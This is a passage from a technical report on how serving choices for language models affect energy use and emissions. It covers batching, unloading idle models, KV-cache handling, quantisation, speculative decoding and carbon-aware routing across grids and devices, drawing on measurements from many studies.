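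Matching by meaning can also return the wrong answer, because similar questions such as "Can I cancel after 14 days?" and "Can I cancel within 14 days?" may need opposite answers. A stored answer can be out of date, for instance after a price change, or may reveal one customer's private information to another. Stored answers suit questions about opening hours and product manuals, provided they have an expiry date and the similarity threshold is strict. They are a poor choice for medical or legal questions, or for anything that depends on the earlier conversation.

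### What can a developer change through an API?

Many developers rent a model through an API, which lets their program send prompts to the provider's servers. They can't choose the GPU, the batch size or the number of bits per weight, but they can decide whether to call a model, which one to call and how much text to send. They can also store answers and route requests in their own code, although a provider may do some routing itself, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.

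APIs generally let developers set a maximum number of output tokens, and those for reasoning models often let them switch reasoning on or off or choose an effort level. If the provider sends the answer piece by piece, the developer's program can test the code as it arrives and end the request early. This saves energy only if the provider's server then stops generating.

The main difficulty is that developers rarely see energy figures. Their bills show token counts, which normally include hidden reasoning. Token counts are enough to compare two prompts or two effort levels on the same model, where fewer tokens almost always mean less energy. They are much less reliable for choosing between models, and outsiders can't measure the energy use of closed models directly. Developers can count tokens per correct answer on a sample of their own requests, but to compare models they have to ask the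 providers for energy data.

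## Which ways of serving a model save energy?

When developers rent a model through an API, whoever runs the accelerators decides how many requests to process together, when to unload an idle model, how many bits to use per weight and which program to run. Green software engineering's general advice to share hardware, avoid idle machines and make programs efficient covers all of these decisions.

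### Batching

During decoding, an accelerator reads all the weights once to produce one token for every request in the batch. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes, so with one request, each token requires 70 gigabytes of memory traffic. With 16 requests, the same read produces 16 tokens, or about 4.4 gigabytes per token.

Batching reduces memory traffic less for long texts, because each request has its own KV cache, which the accelerator reads at every step along with the weights. In Llama 3 70B, a request's cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes after 131,000. A batch of 16 therefore cuts the traffic per token from 71.3 to 5.7 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens, a factor of 12.5, but only from 112.9 to 47.3 gigabytes at 131,000, a factor of 2.4. Prefill of a long prompt also gains little from batching, because it already uses each weight thousands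 of times.

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of batching on five small models, using one NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPU at a time. The table gives the H200 results for answers of ten tokens. Each number is the energy per output token for a single request divided by that for a batch of 16.

| Tokens of context | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B |
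|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6.31 | 4.67 | 3.85 | 12.59 | 6.60 |
| 1,024 | 3.19 | 2.66 | 2.15 | 11.88 | 4.75 |
| 2,048 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.47 | 6.41 | 3.18 |
| 4,096 | 1.17 | 1.22 | out of memory | 3.93 | 1.90 |

Vellaisamy and colleagues attribute the falling gain from batching to the growing KV cache, but with ten-token answers prefill probably matters more. In a separate test on the H100, Llama-3.2-1B used 86 joules per request to read a 4,096-token prompt and write a single token. A full request with the same prompt length and a ten-token answer used 75 joules on the H200, so almost all of that must have been prefill. With 512-token answers, batching still cut the energy per token by a factor of 3.7 at 4,096 tokens of context and 11.2 at 512 tokens. Batching therefore saves little energy for a service that reads long documents and returns one-word labels, but a lot for a chatbot.

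Most of the energy saving from batching requests comes at small batch sizes. With 512 tokens of context, batching four requests saved Llama-3.2-1B 79 per cent as much energy as batching 16. Larger batches can still help. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that going from 32 requests to 256 cut a 70-billion-weight model's energy per token by about 25 per cent. Some large models run out of memory before larger batches stop saving energy. Chung and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's energy efficiency was still improving at the largest batch that fitted on eight B200 GPUs.

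Simple batching programs can also waste energy by padding every prompt to the length of the longest one in the batch. If a 200-token prompt shares a batch with a 4,000-token prompt, the GPU processes 8,000 tokens to serve 4,200. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, tested this on an H100 with chat prompts of 200 to 4,000 tokens and answers of mostly 10 to 300. For Llama 3.1 8B, energy per real input token was lowest with two requests in the batch and almost 25 per cent higher with 16. Energy per output token, however, kept falling as the batch grew. These two results are hard to reconcile, because batching a fixed set of requests doesn't change how many real tokens go in or come out. Padding still wastes energy, though, and operators can avoid most of it by grouping prompts of similar length.

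### Energy per token and energy per request

Vellaisamy and colleagues divide the energy of a batch into a fixed part, which includes prefill, and a part that grows with every token:

energy = fixed energy + tokens per answer × energy per step

Longer answers spread the fixed part of each request's energy over more tokens, so a service judged only by energy per token can look more efficient while using more electricity. In a batch of 16 with 4,096 tokens of context, lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut Llama-3.2-1B's energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72 but raised its energy per request from 75 joules to 371.

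The formula is roughly accurate for answers of a few hundred tokens but not for much longer ones, because the cache keeps growing. Llama-3.2-3B used 0.34 joules per token for 128-token answers and 1.6 joules per token for 8,192-token answers.

### Delay and queueing

A larger batch means more work at every step, so each user's tokens arrive more slowly. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, measured 11 models on H100 and H200 GPUs, with short prompts and answers of 512 tokens. Increasing the batch from one request to 32 lengthened the time between tokens by 9 to 34 per cent in dense models. In mixture-of-experts models, where a larger batch uses more of the experts, the time grew 2.5 to 4 times.

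Batching saves dense models a lot of energy and adds little delay. Qwen3-14B used 5.64 joules per token when it served one request and 0.136 in a batch of 64, which is 41 times less. The time between tokens rose only from 15.4 to 17.9 milliseconds. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mixture of experts, used about an eighth of the energy per token in the larger batch, but the time between tokens rose almost fivefold. It still produced 39 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

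Batching requires enough requests, however. If two arrive each second and the server waits until it has 16, the first one waits 7.5 seconds. Current serving programs avoid this delay through continuous batching, which lets a request join at any step and leave as soon as its answer is complete. The batch size then depends on the traffic. With two requests a second that take five seconds each, about ten are in progress at any time. A popular service gets large batches without making anyone wait, but a company that runs its own copy of a model for a few hundred employees usually has too little traffic to do so.

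The Green Software Foundation's advice to queue non-urgent work is even better for running language models than for running an online shop. Queuing saves the shop energy only if it can run fewer servers. A company that collects documents during the day and classifies them together at night with a language model also uses less energy per document, because it can fill the GPU's memory with requests.

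### When is it worth unloading a model?

A loaded model draws electricity even when nobody is using it. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), Lei, Fernandez and colleagues monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days and looked for idle periods, in which a program occupied a GPU but did almost nothing for at least five seconds. In jobs that served models to users, idle periods took up 61 per cent of the running time and 48 per cent of the energy. When Lei and colleagues replayed five request patterns from commercial services on their own GPUs, idle periods accounted for 7 to 65 per cent of the energy. The replays used one model and a fixed number of GPUs, so they are only a rough guide to how much energy large providers waste.

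An idle CPU lowers its power, but a GPU with a program loaded mostly does not. Lei and colleagues left such a GPU idle for 34 minutes, and its power never fell. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) traced the higher idle power to the CUDA context, the working session that a program needs to use an NVIDIA GPU. Once a context is open, the driver holds the clock at full speed. On an H100, this raised idle power from 72 to 122 watts, regardless of model size. When Vadari filled the memory of four types of GPU step by step, the amount of data changed idle power by less than a watt.

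Serverless and on-demand execution avoid this by releasing the GPU between requests, at the price of a cold start for the next one. As *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) explains for vLLM, a widely used serving program, the software builds the model's layers in GPU memory, copies in the weights and then runs a trial batch to find out how much memory it needs. All this takes energy as well as time, so unloading pays only if

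idle gap > loading energy / idle power saved

If loading takes 30 watt-hours and releasing the GPU saves 100 watts, unloading the model saves energy only when the gap between requests is longer than the break-even time of 30 / 100 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. Because nobody knows in advance how long a gap will last, a reasonable policy is to wait for the break-even time and then unload. This never uses more than twice the idle and loading energy that would be needed if the length of every gap were known.

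Real break-even times on a single GPU are often shorter. Vadari calculates 1.2 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on an H100 and, from published loading times, 4.5 minutes for a 70-billion-weight model. These figures count all the power the GPU draws during loading, including the 72 watts it would draw even when empty. Subtracting those 72 watts reduces the 4.5 minutes to about 3.4. But the calculation leaves out the power used by the processor and disks that supply the weights.

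Whether unloading a model saves energy also depends on what happens to the GPU afterwards. Leaving an H100 empty saves only 50 watts. If the operator can switch off a server with eight H100s, which draws about 2.5 kilowatts when idle, 43 seconds is enough to save the 30 watt-hours used to load a model (not counting the energy needed to restart the server). If another customer uses the GPU, the operator may be able to run one fewer GPU.

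The number of cold starts also matters. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of traffic to rarely used models and released each model's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. This freed 47.8 per cent of the GPU time but caused an average of about 99 cold starts per GPU each day. Half of the free periods lasted about a minute or less, while those longer than an hour made up 59 per cent of the freed time. Waiting ten minutes longer before releasing the GPUs would therefore avoid most of the cold starts and keep much of the benefit.

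For a model that has to stay ready, lowering the GPU's clock while the model stays loaded is now a better option than unloading it. NVIDIA's driver has allowed this since late 2025 through a setting called CUDA_DISABLE_PERF_BOOST. In Vadari's tests, the setting brought an H100 back to 73 watts. The first request after a pause took about 150 milliseconds longer than normal, and later ones were as fast as before. In Vadari's 24-hour simulations, unloading at the break-even time saved 8 to 23 per cent of the idle energy and caused 48 to 100 cold starts. By the same power figures, the driver setting would save about 40 per cent with no cold starts. But it doesn't free the GPU for anyone else, so serverless execution is still better where many rarely used models can share a few GPUs.

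Operators can also save energy by following the usual advice to pack work onto fewer machines, but users notice the slower responses. Lei and colleagues replayed requests for a coding assistant on eight GPUs, first spreading the work evenly and then concentrating it on a few while the rest ran at low clock speeds. Concentrating the work cut energy use to 56 per cent of the original. The 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5 per cent of requests exceed, rose by 80 per cent with four busy GPUs and by 93 per cent with two.

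*Tandem* (2026) reports that keeping a model loaded also raised an idle phone's power draw from 0.48 to 0.89 watts, while unloading the model meant a nine-second wait the next time it was used.

### Stateless design and the KV cache

The Foundation advises developers to keep services stateless so that they can run on smaller machines. This is hard to apply to a language model, because the KV cache is state, and a server that discards it between turns has to compute it again. Suppose a conversation has ten turns and each adds 500 tokens. A stateless server processes 500 tokens at the first turn, 1,000 at the second and so on up to 5,000 at the tenth, or 27,500 in total. A server that keeps the cache processes each token once, or 5,000 in total. The saving is all in prefill, because decoding has to read the cached keys and values either way.

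After 5,000 tokens, the cache for Llama 3 70B takes up 1.6 gigabytes. Since full memory draws no more power than empty memory, holding the cache between turns directly uses almost no extra energy. But it leaves less memory for other requests, which makes batches smaller. Chung and colleagues' measurements of Qwen 3 32B on a B200 give an idea of the size of this effect. In ordinary conversation, the model used 0.151 joules per token with batches of up to 512 requests and 0.209 with batches of 128, or 38 per cent more.

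A server can also move the cache to its main memory until the user replies. Recomputing 5,000 tokens takes about 700 trillion operations, which would occupy an H100 for about a second at the arithmetic speed that Ma and colleagues measured. Copying the 1.6-gigabyte cache back at 50 gigabytes a second takes about 0.03 seconds. The stored cache needs an expiry time because some users never reply.

Requests that begin with the same text can share one copy of the cache for that part. This is useful when an application sends the same long instructions with every request. The texts have to match from the first token, because each key and value depends on all the tokens before it. A developer who puts the user's name or the time of day at the top of the prompt prevents sharing, but can restore it by moving that line to the end.

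Developers can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the application's own code stateless and storing the cache on the model server. If that server fails, another can rebuild the cache from the text of the conversation, which uses extra energy but loses no data. The load balancer should send each user back to the same server where possible, which makes it harder to spread work freely across servers.

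The cache also makes it harder for models to share a GPU. *Tangram* (2025) points out that serving programs typically reserve as much GPU memory as they can for the cache before any requests arrive. In Vadari's tests, a model with 15 gigabytes of weights occupied 72 gigabytes under vLLM. A second model would not have fitted, even though the GPU was idle. *Tangram* instead uses the memory between jobs to keep the weights of recently used models in place, so that a model doesn't have to be reloaded for its next request.

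### Fewer bits per weight

Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Using 8 bits halves the data read during decoding, and using 4 bits halves it again. *The 1/W Law* (2026) calculates that 8-bit weights would cut the time an H100 system needs to read a 70-billion-weight Llama model from 6.72 to 3.36 milliseconds and roughly double the tokens per joule. The gain would be smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which already read fewer weights per token.

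Measurements are less uniform. Delavande and colleagues ran seven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in 32-bit, two 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They separated prompt processing from answer generation by first generating one token per prompt, then the full answer.

In prefill, lowering precision from 32 bits to 16 or 8 cut the GPU's energy use by up to a factor of four in the larger models. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and the H100 has circuits called tensor cores that multiply low-precision numbers quickly. Prefill ran up to ten times faster, but the GPU drew more power, so the energy saving was smaller than the speed-up. Models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights gained almost nothing, because their computations were too small to use these circuits fully.

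In decoding, the 16-bit and 4-bit versions used about as much energy per token as the 32-bit ones, and the 8-bit versions often used two to three times as much. The library that Delavande and colleagues used, bitsandbytes, has to convert compressed weights back to a longer format before calculating with them. This adds many small operations, and the GPU draws about 120 watts even while idle between them. These results come from one library with little batching, so they are not a reason to avoid 8-bit numbers in general.

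Chung and colleagues tested 8-bit floating-point versions of large models in vLLM, which can calculate in that format directly. Whether these versions saved energy depended on the size of the batch:

| Requests in the batch | Comparisons in which 8 bits used less energy | Median change in energy, 16 to 8 bits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% |
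| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% |

In small batches the extra conversions cost more than the faster arithmetic saved. (The table leaves out one coding model, whose 8-bit version always used more energy because of a limitation in vLLM at the time.)

Other tests on busy machines found larger savings. *TokenPowerBench* found a saving of roughly 30 per cent for three models with 180 to 480 billion weights. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) measured 42.3 per cent for a 70-billion-weight model on A100 GPUs. That figure compares totals across all the GPUs assigned to each version, so some of the saving may come from using fewer of them. That would still be a benefit of quantisation, because a model that takes up half the memory can run on fewer GPUs. On the same number of GPUs, it leaves more room for KV caches and so for larger batches.

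Quantisation reduces accuracy when the rounding is too coarse. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If one weight in a group is 1.5 and the rest are smaller than 0.1, the 16 values must be about 0.2 apart to reach 1.5, and all the other weights round to zero. Good methods therefore scale weights in small groups or treat unusually large values separately, as bitsandbytes does in its 8-bit format. With 8 bits the loss is usually very small. The loss is more likely to matter with 4 bits or fewer, in small models, and in long calculations or programs, where one wrong token can spoil the answer. If quantisation saves 11 per cent of the energy but the share of correct answers falls from 80 to 71 per cent, the energy per correct answer does not fall.

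### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to a model's output. Removing individual weights leaves zeros scattered through the model's matrices. GPUs read and multiply whole blocks of numbers, including zeros, so this saves little energy unless the chip and the program can both skip the zeros. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the A100 can skip two weights in every four. Removing whole layers or attention heads leaves a smaller model that uses less energy on any hardware, but it usually loses more accuracy and needs some retraining.

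Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model needs no special software, but training it takes energy. If distillation uses 10 megawatt-hours and the small model saves 0.1 watt-hours per request, it takes 100 million requests to save as much energy as distillation used. Starting from a model that someone else has already distilled avoids using this energy again.

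A distilled model still has to suit the task. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave three models 500 mathematics problems and let them reason for up to 1,024 tokens. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used 3,149 joules per request on the H100 and solved 38 per cent of the problems, while Qwen3-8B used 2,351 joules and solved 69 per cent.

### Serving programs

The program that runs a model can affect energy use as much as the model itself. Delavande and colleagues compared Hugging Face's Transformers, a general-purpose library that handled requests one after another, with its Text Generation Inference (TGI), a server built for continuous batching. Switching from Transformers to TGI cut the energy per request for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.12 to 0.0096 watt-hours, a factor of 12.5. Most of the saving probably comes from batching. Some may come from lower numerical precision, because the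 paper describes the Transformers version as 16-bit in one place and 32-bit in another.

Delavande and colleagues also varied the timing of 10,000 requests. When the requests arrived exactly half a second apart, the energy per request fell to 0.0011 watt-hours, which they present as a hundredfold saving from better scheduling. That figure cannot include all the energy the GPU used, because an H100 at the paper's stated idle power of 120 watts uses 0.017 watt-hours in half a second, 15 times as much. The 12.5-fold saving is much more plausible. TGI also served Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s for as little as 0.024 watt-hours per request, a fifth of what the 8B model used in Transformers, though this figure may also leave out some of the GPUs' energy use.

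Individual features of a serving program can also save a lot of energy. FlashAttention-2 calculates attention in small blocks so the GPU doesn't have to write large intermediate results to memory. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that it cut Llama-3.2-3B's energy per token on an H100 by 13 per cent for a single request with 512 tokens of context, and by 52 per cent for 16 requests with 2,048.

CUDA graphs reduce the time a GPU spends waiting for instructions. Normally, the CPU starts a long series of operations on the GPU for every token. With a CUDA graph, the program records the series once and replays it as a unit. When Ma and colleagues turned on CUDA graphs for a single user, energy use fell from 8.02 to 2.12 joules per token for GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture of experts with many small operations. It fell only from 12.80 to 12.65 for Gemma-4-31B, a dense model whose operations are much larger.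 In a batch of 64, GLM-4.7-Flash used 21 per cent less energy with CUDA graphs.

The main serving programs already use CUDA graphs wherever they can. A company that runs a model in a general-purpose library should therefore switch to one of these programs before trying anything more elaborate.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces several tokens for one user from a single read of the large model's weights. A small, fast drafter proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If the drafter proposes five tokens and only the first three are accepted, one pass yields four tokens.

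Speculative decoding makes answers faster, but faster answers do not always use less energy. In *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies*, Dutta, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 4-bit weights, one request at a time. An advanced drafting method gave the best result, cutting energy use by a factor of 2.5 for Vicuna-13B on programming problems. With a simpler method, Qwen3-8B answered school mathematics questions 1.19 times as fast but used about 10 per cent more energy. Dutta and colleagues attribute such cases partly to the extra work of managing two models, much of which falls on the CPU and memory.

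Ma and colleagues compared five drafting methods on their 11 models. For a single user writing code, the best method for each model saved a median of 54 per cent of the decoding energy. In a batch of 64, the savings ranged from 15 to 52 per cent. Batching already spreads the energy used to read the weights across requests, and the GPU has less spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafted tokens that it will reject. Several of the weaker methods increased energy use at that batch size.

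The savings also depend on how predictable the text is. At a batch size of 64, they were typically 11 percentage points lower for conversation than for code. One drafter for Qwen3-Coder-30B got 5.9 tokens accepted per pass on code but only two to three on conversation. As a result, it cut energy use by 51 per cent on code but increased it on conversation. Operators have to test a drafter on the text their own users produce.

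Speculative decoding is most useful when a service needs to be fast. Ma and colleagues set a limit of 25 milliseconds per token and looked for the configuration that met it with the least energy. On 10 of the 11 models, the best configuration with speculative decoding used 18 to 69 per cent less energy than the best without it. The eleventh, Gemma-4-31B, could not meet the limit without speculative decoding. A service whose users can wait a little longer should enlarge its batches first, since that alone can cut the energy per token by more than a factor of ten.

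## Does it help to move AI work to cleaner grids, other hours or users' devices?

Carbon awareness means running a program on cleaner electricity while using about the same amount. The Green Software Foundation gives approximate carbon emissions of 20 grams per kilowatt-hour for Sweden, 350 for Germany and 700 for Poland. Moving work from Poland to Sweden would therefore cut the emissions from its electricity use by a factor of about 35, which is more than almost any change to a model or serving program could achieve.

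### Choosing a region or an hour

Carbon intensity also changes during the day. As *Aceso* (2026) notes, it tends to fall around midday, when solar panels produce most, and rise in the evening. Suppose a company's model evaluation will run an eight-GPU server for four hours at 8 kilowatts, using 32 kilowatt-hours. If the job starts at 6 p.m., when the grid emits 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, it causes 14.4 kg of emissions. If it starts at 11 the next morning, when the grid emits 200 grams, it causes 6.4 kg, a saving of 8 kg, or 56 per cent.

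This assumes that the company gives up the server in the meantime. If it keeps the server reserved, the machine idles for 17 hours at about 2.5 kilowatts and uses 42.5 kilowatt-hours, more than the job itself. At an average of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that adds 17 kg, twice what the company hoped to save.

Giving up the server may not help either. If another customer takes it for the evening, that customer's job runs on the dirtier electricity. In a data centre whose accelerators are busy day and night, changing the order of the jobs barely changes total emissions. Time-shifting needs spare capacity, and accelerators are expensive to leave idle. A company that trains only during the cleanest 12 hours of each day needs twice as many accelerators to finish on the same date. *Energy-Aware Workflow Execution* (2025) warns that simple time-shifting can create new peaks in demand, which lead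 to more hardware and so to more embodied emissions.

Moving work to another region generally saves more carbon than moving it to another hour, according to *CarbonEdge* (2025). *Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that carbon intensity varied over time by a factor of 2.7 to 5.9 within each of four regions. Between countries, annual averages differed by a factor of 20, from 35 grams in Switzerland to 705 in India. Grids with steady nuclear or hydroelectric power change little from hour to hour, so a developer who has already moved a job to one of them gains almost nothing by also delaying it.

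Moving work to cleaner grids or other hours suits training, evaluation and bulk processing. InfoQ's *Minimising the Impact of Machine Learning on our Climate* describes training as important "but rarely urgent". It may be urgent for a laboratory racing to release a model, but that laboratory can still choose a region with a clean grid before training starts, which causes no delay if the accelerators are available there.

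### Average or marginal carbon intensity?

The figures so far are averages, which divide the emissions of all the power stations on a grid by their total output. Marginal carbon intensity counts only the power stations that respond when demand changes. The two can recommend opposite actions, as in this invented example:

| Region | Average intensity | What supplies the extra electricity | Marginal intensity |
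|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 g/kWh | A gas power station | 490 g/kWh |
| South | 600 g/kWh | A wind farm with unused output | 0 g/kWh |

South can have unused wind power even though it burns coal, because coal power stations take hours to slow down and the grid operator turns down the wind farm instead. A job that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours causes 50 kg of emissions in North and 600 kg in South by the average figures, but 490 kg in North and none in South by the marginal figures.

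Supporters of marginal intensity argue that it measures how a decision changes emissions. Moving a job to North, for example, doesn't make the existing nuclear and hydroelectric stations produce more. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) lists Microsoft and WattTime, which supplies marginal data, among the measure's advocates. *CATS* (2026), a simulator for scheduling AI work, uses marginal intensity.

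The main objection to marginal intensity is that nobody can observe which power station responded to a particular job. Suppliers such as WattTime estimate it with models, and WattTime acknowledges that no direct measurement exists to check them against. Electricity Maps, which supplies average data, has stopped offering marginal figures. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. Google's time-shifting system, described in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (2021), uses forecasts of average intensity. Average intensity is also easier to plan with. When *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days a week apart, average intensity followed a similar pattern on both, while marginal intensity differed greatly.

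Wiesner and Kao add that marginal intensity does not show how much clean power is left. If a wind farm has 5 megawatts to spare and ten companies each move 2 megawatts of work there, other power stations have to supply the remaining 15. Wiesner and Kao would prefer grid operators to publish the amount of surplus power, as California's already does every hour. This matters for AI because a large data centre can use up a surplus by itself.

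Average intensity is better for reporting because others can check it against public data. Marginal intensity is more relevant to deciding where to run a job, but estimates of it are uncertain. The safest moves are those that lower estimated emissions by both measures. Even a move to Sweden is less certain to cut emissions than the country's average intensity suggests. Sweden exports electricity, so extra use there may cause power stations in neighbouring countries to burn more coal or gas.

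### Requests that cannot wait

A chatbot service can send questions to regions with cleaner grids, though it can't delay them until cleaner hours. *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 16 data centres, using speed and power measurements from NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The simulation required the first token within three seconds and later tokens within 100 or 200 milliseconds each, depending on the model. The best scheduler cut emissions by 54 to 60 per cent at low demand, compared with sending requests to each data centre in turn. At high demand, the cut was at most about 35 per cent because the clean data centres filled up.

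A simpler scheduler sent each request to the cleanest data centre predicted to be fast enough, which overloaded those sites. At moderate demand, up to 45 per cent of requests to one model missed the time limits. Using many schedulers caused a similar problem. When Topcu and colleagues doubled the number of schedulers without adding GPUs, the share of late requests rose from 10 to 19 per cent, because more schedulers sent work to the same clean sites at once.

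The machines that requests were moved away from also kept using electricity. Under the best scheduler, copies of one model were idle for 33 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on demand. Idle GPUs and their host computers caused 28 to 81 per cent of the remaining emissions, mostly on the dirtier grids. An operator who moves requests away from a region with a dirty grid should therefore switch off machines there too. Topcu and colleagues also note that rules on where data may be stored, such as those in the EU's data protection law, limit the choice of region.

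The evidence from real machines is much weaker. In *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, Bernhard and Yardimci (2026) tested a router made by their company, Solyx AI, on GPUs in Arizona and Virginia for 48 hours. At the strongest carbon-aware setting, the share of requests going to Arizona, usually the cleaner region, rose from 56 to 63 per cent. Estimated emissions fell by only 1.45 per cent, and the 95th-percentile response time rose from 18.7 to 20.9 seconds. They deliberately overloaded the system, and the test was too short to show the typical saving.

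Bernhard and Yardimci then simulated a year of requests across 19 US regions using marginal emissions data. Emissions fell by 23 per cent with a cautious policy and by 51 per cent with one that could send half of all traffic to a single region. The larger figure drops to 34 per cent if hours of surplus renewable power get no special credit. Both policies used the actual carbon intensity in each hour, which a real router can only forecast, and the simulation left out network delay. About 60 per cent of the larger saving came from ranking the regions once by their annual figures, so many operators could get most of the benefit without a live router.

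They also could not rent H100 GPUs in the parts of California with the most surplus solar power. Their router at first ranked Atlanta, at about 603 grams per kilowatt-hour, ahead of Dallas, at about 568, because it used an index that compares each region only with its own usual range, and 568 grams was high for Dallas.

How busy a server is can affect emissions more than which grid powers it. On an H100, Bernhard and Yardimci measured 3.37 joules per token with few requests and 0.104 with many. At those rates, generating a million tokens causes about 19 grams of emissions on a nearly idle server in Sweden, compared with 10 on a busy server in Germany. Starting a new server in a region with a cleaner grid can therefore increase emissions if it handles few requests.

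Conversations are harder to move than single questions because the KV cache stays in the old region. The new server has to process the whole history again, so moving reduces emissions only if

new region's intensity / old region's intensity < energy with the cache / energy without it

Zhang and colleagues calculate that moving a conversation with 4,000 tokens of history is worthwhile only if the new region's electricity is at least 68 per cent cleaner. A conversation on a 350-gram grid would therefore have to move to a grid below about 112 grams. In the ShareGPT collection of real conversations, 40 per cent of queries had at least 4,000 tokens of history. The threshold is somewhat too strict, because the calculation considers only one turn and later turns would also run on cleaner electricity.

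Zhang and colleagues built a router that takes the cache into account. In simulations, it emitted 16 per cent less than a carbon-aware router that ignored the cache, and 23 per cent less in conversations of more than 30 turns. A good general rule is to choose a region when a conversation starts and move the conversation later only if the difference in emissions is large.

### Should the server be close to the user?

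The Green Software Foundation's *Architecture* patterns include "Choose the region that is closest to users", but generated text contains very little data to send. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes. *Assessing the Carbon Footprint of Virtual Meetings* (Mortas, 2026) collects estimates of 0.12 to 0.26 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte for mobile networks and 0.00002 to 0.1 for fixed ones. Even at the highest figure, sending the answer takes 1.9 joules. Generating it takes about 860 joules at the 1.72 joules per token measured in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), or 52 joules on Bernhard and Yardimci's busy H100.

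Chatbots usually send an answer in many small pieces, and the packaging around each piece adds data. If this made the answer 50 times larger, sending it would use 94 joules by the same estimate, more than the computation on the busy H100. But estimates per gigabyte exaggerate the effect of extra traffic, because networks use most of their electricity whether or not anyone is sending data.

GSMA's *Energy Implications of AI for Mobile Operators* (2026) explains that a network's energy use depends mainly on its capacity, coverage and equipment. TahawulTech's *Telefonica works on lowering energy consumption* reports that the Spanish operator Telefónica used 12 per cent less energy in 2025 than in 2015, although its traffic had risen by 1,200 per cent. An analysis published by Meta estimates that a person who watches about a hundred videos a day over 4G raises electricity use by only 2.9 per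 cent compared with no traffic.

A closer data centre also shortens only the long-distance part of the route, since the answer still passes through the same phone mast or home router. For text, developers should therefore give carbon intensity priority over distance, as long as the response is fast enough. Moving the 860-joule answer from Germany to Sweden cuts emissions by about 0.08 grams, more than 400 times the emissions from sending it, even by the highest mobile estimate.

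For most training, too, moving the data takes far less energy than the computation. Copying a 22-terabyte training set over a fixed network takes at most 2.2 megawatt-hours by these estimates, while training the Olmo 3 base model took 1,515 megawatt-hours.

For video calls with the camera on, however, Mortas measured 18 megabytes a minute. By the per-gigabyte estimates, an hour of such a call over a mobile network uses 0.13 to 0.28 kilowatt-hours, as much as 500 to 1,100 median Gemini text prompts. The call probably adds much less electricity than that, for the reasons above, but constant video from many cameras can force an operator to add capacity.

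### Running models on users' devices

Since sending text takes so little energy, the case for running a language model on a phone or laptop depends mainly on how efficiently the device computes. A device avoids the data centre's cooling, but it usually serves one person and so cannot batch requests. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran the same models on an Apple desktop computer with an M4 Max chip and on NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU. The results for Qwen3-8B show how much batching matters:

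| Hardware | Requests at once | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | 1 | about 15,100 J |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1 | 6,449 J |
| NVIDIA B200 | 64 | 548 J |

The Apple figure, calculated from the reported accuracy and accuracy per joule, is probably too high. It implies that the chip drew about 350 watts, but the lowest power rating among the tested machines, evidently Apple's, is 145 watts. At 145 watts, a query would use about 6,200 joules, roughly the same as on a B200 handling one request, but 11 times as much as on a B200 handling a batch of 64. The B200 figures leave out the host computer and cooling. If accelerators use 58 per cent of the electricity, as they do at Google, each query in the batch uses about 945 joules in total, less than a sixth of the 6,200 joules estimated for Apple.

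Comparisons that favour laptops usually leave out batching. *GreenBench* (2026) found that an Apple M4 Pro used 16 to 44 times less energy per token than an H100, but the H100 was serving only one user, and the paper assumed that the Apple chip drew 10 watts. The Apple chip's 0.22 joules per token for a 7-billion-weight model is about twice what Bernhard and Yardimci measured for an 8-billion-weight model on a busy H100. A laptop is therefore a good alternative to a company's own server that is idle most of the day, but not to a popular cloud service.

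Phones can use less energy per query than a workstation GPU when running very small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, which used about 350 joules per query, compared with about 550 for a workstation GPU handling one request at a time. But the phone took 37 seconds instead of 2.5, and got 38 per cent of answers right instead of 44.5.

Slowing the phone's chips can save more. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cut the power of a phone's AI processor and memory by 44 per cent while the phone still wrote more than ten tokens a second, about twice as fast as people read. At its normal settings, the phone drew at least 38 per cent more power running the model itself than sending the text to the cloud. Users' batteries may therefore drain faster even when total energy use falls.

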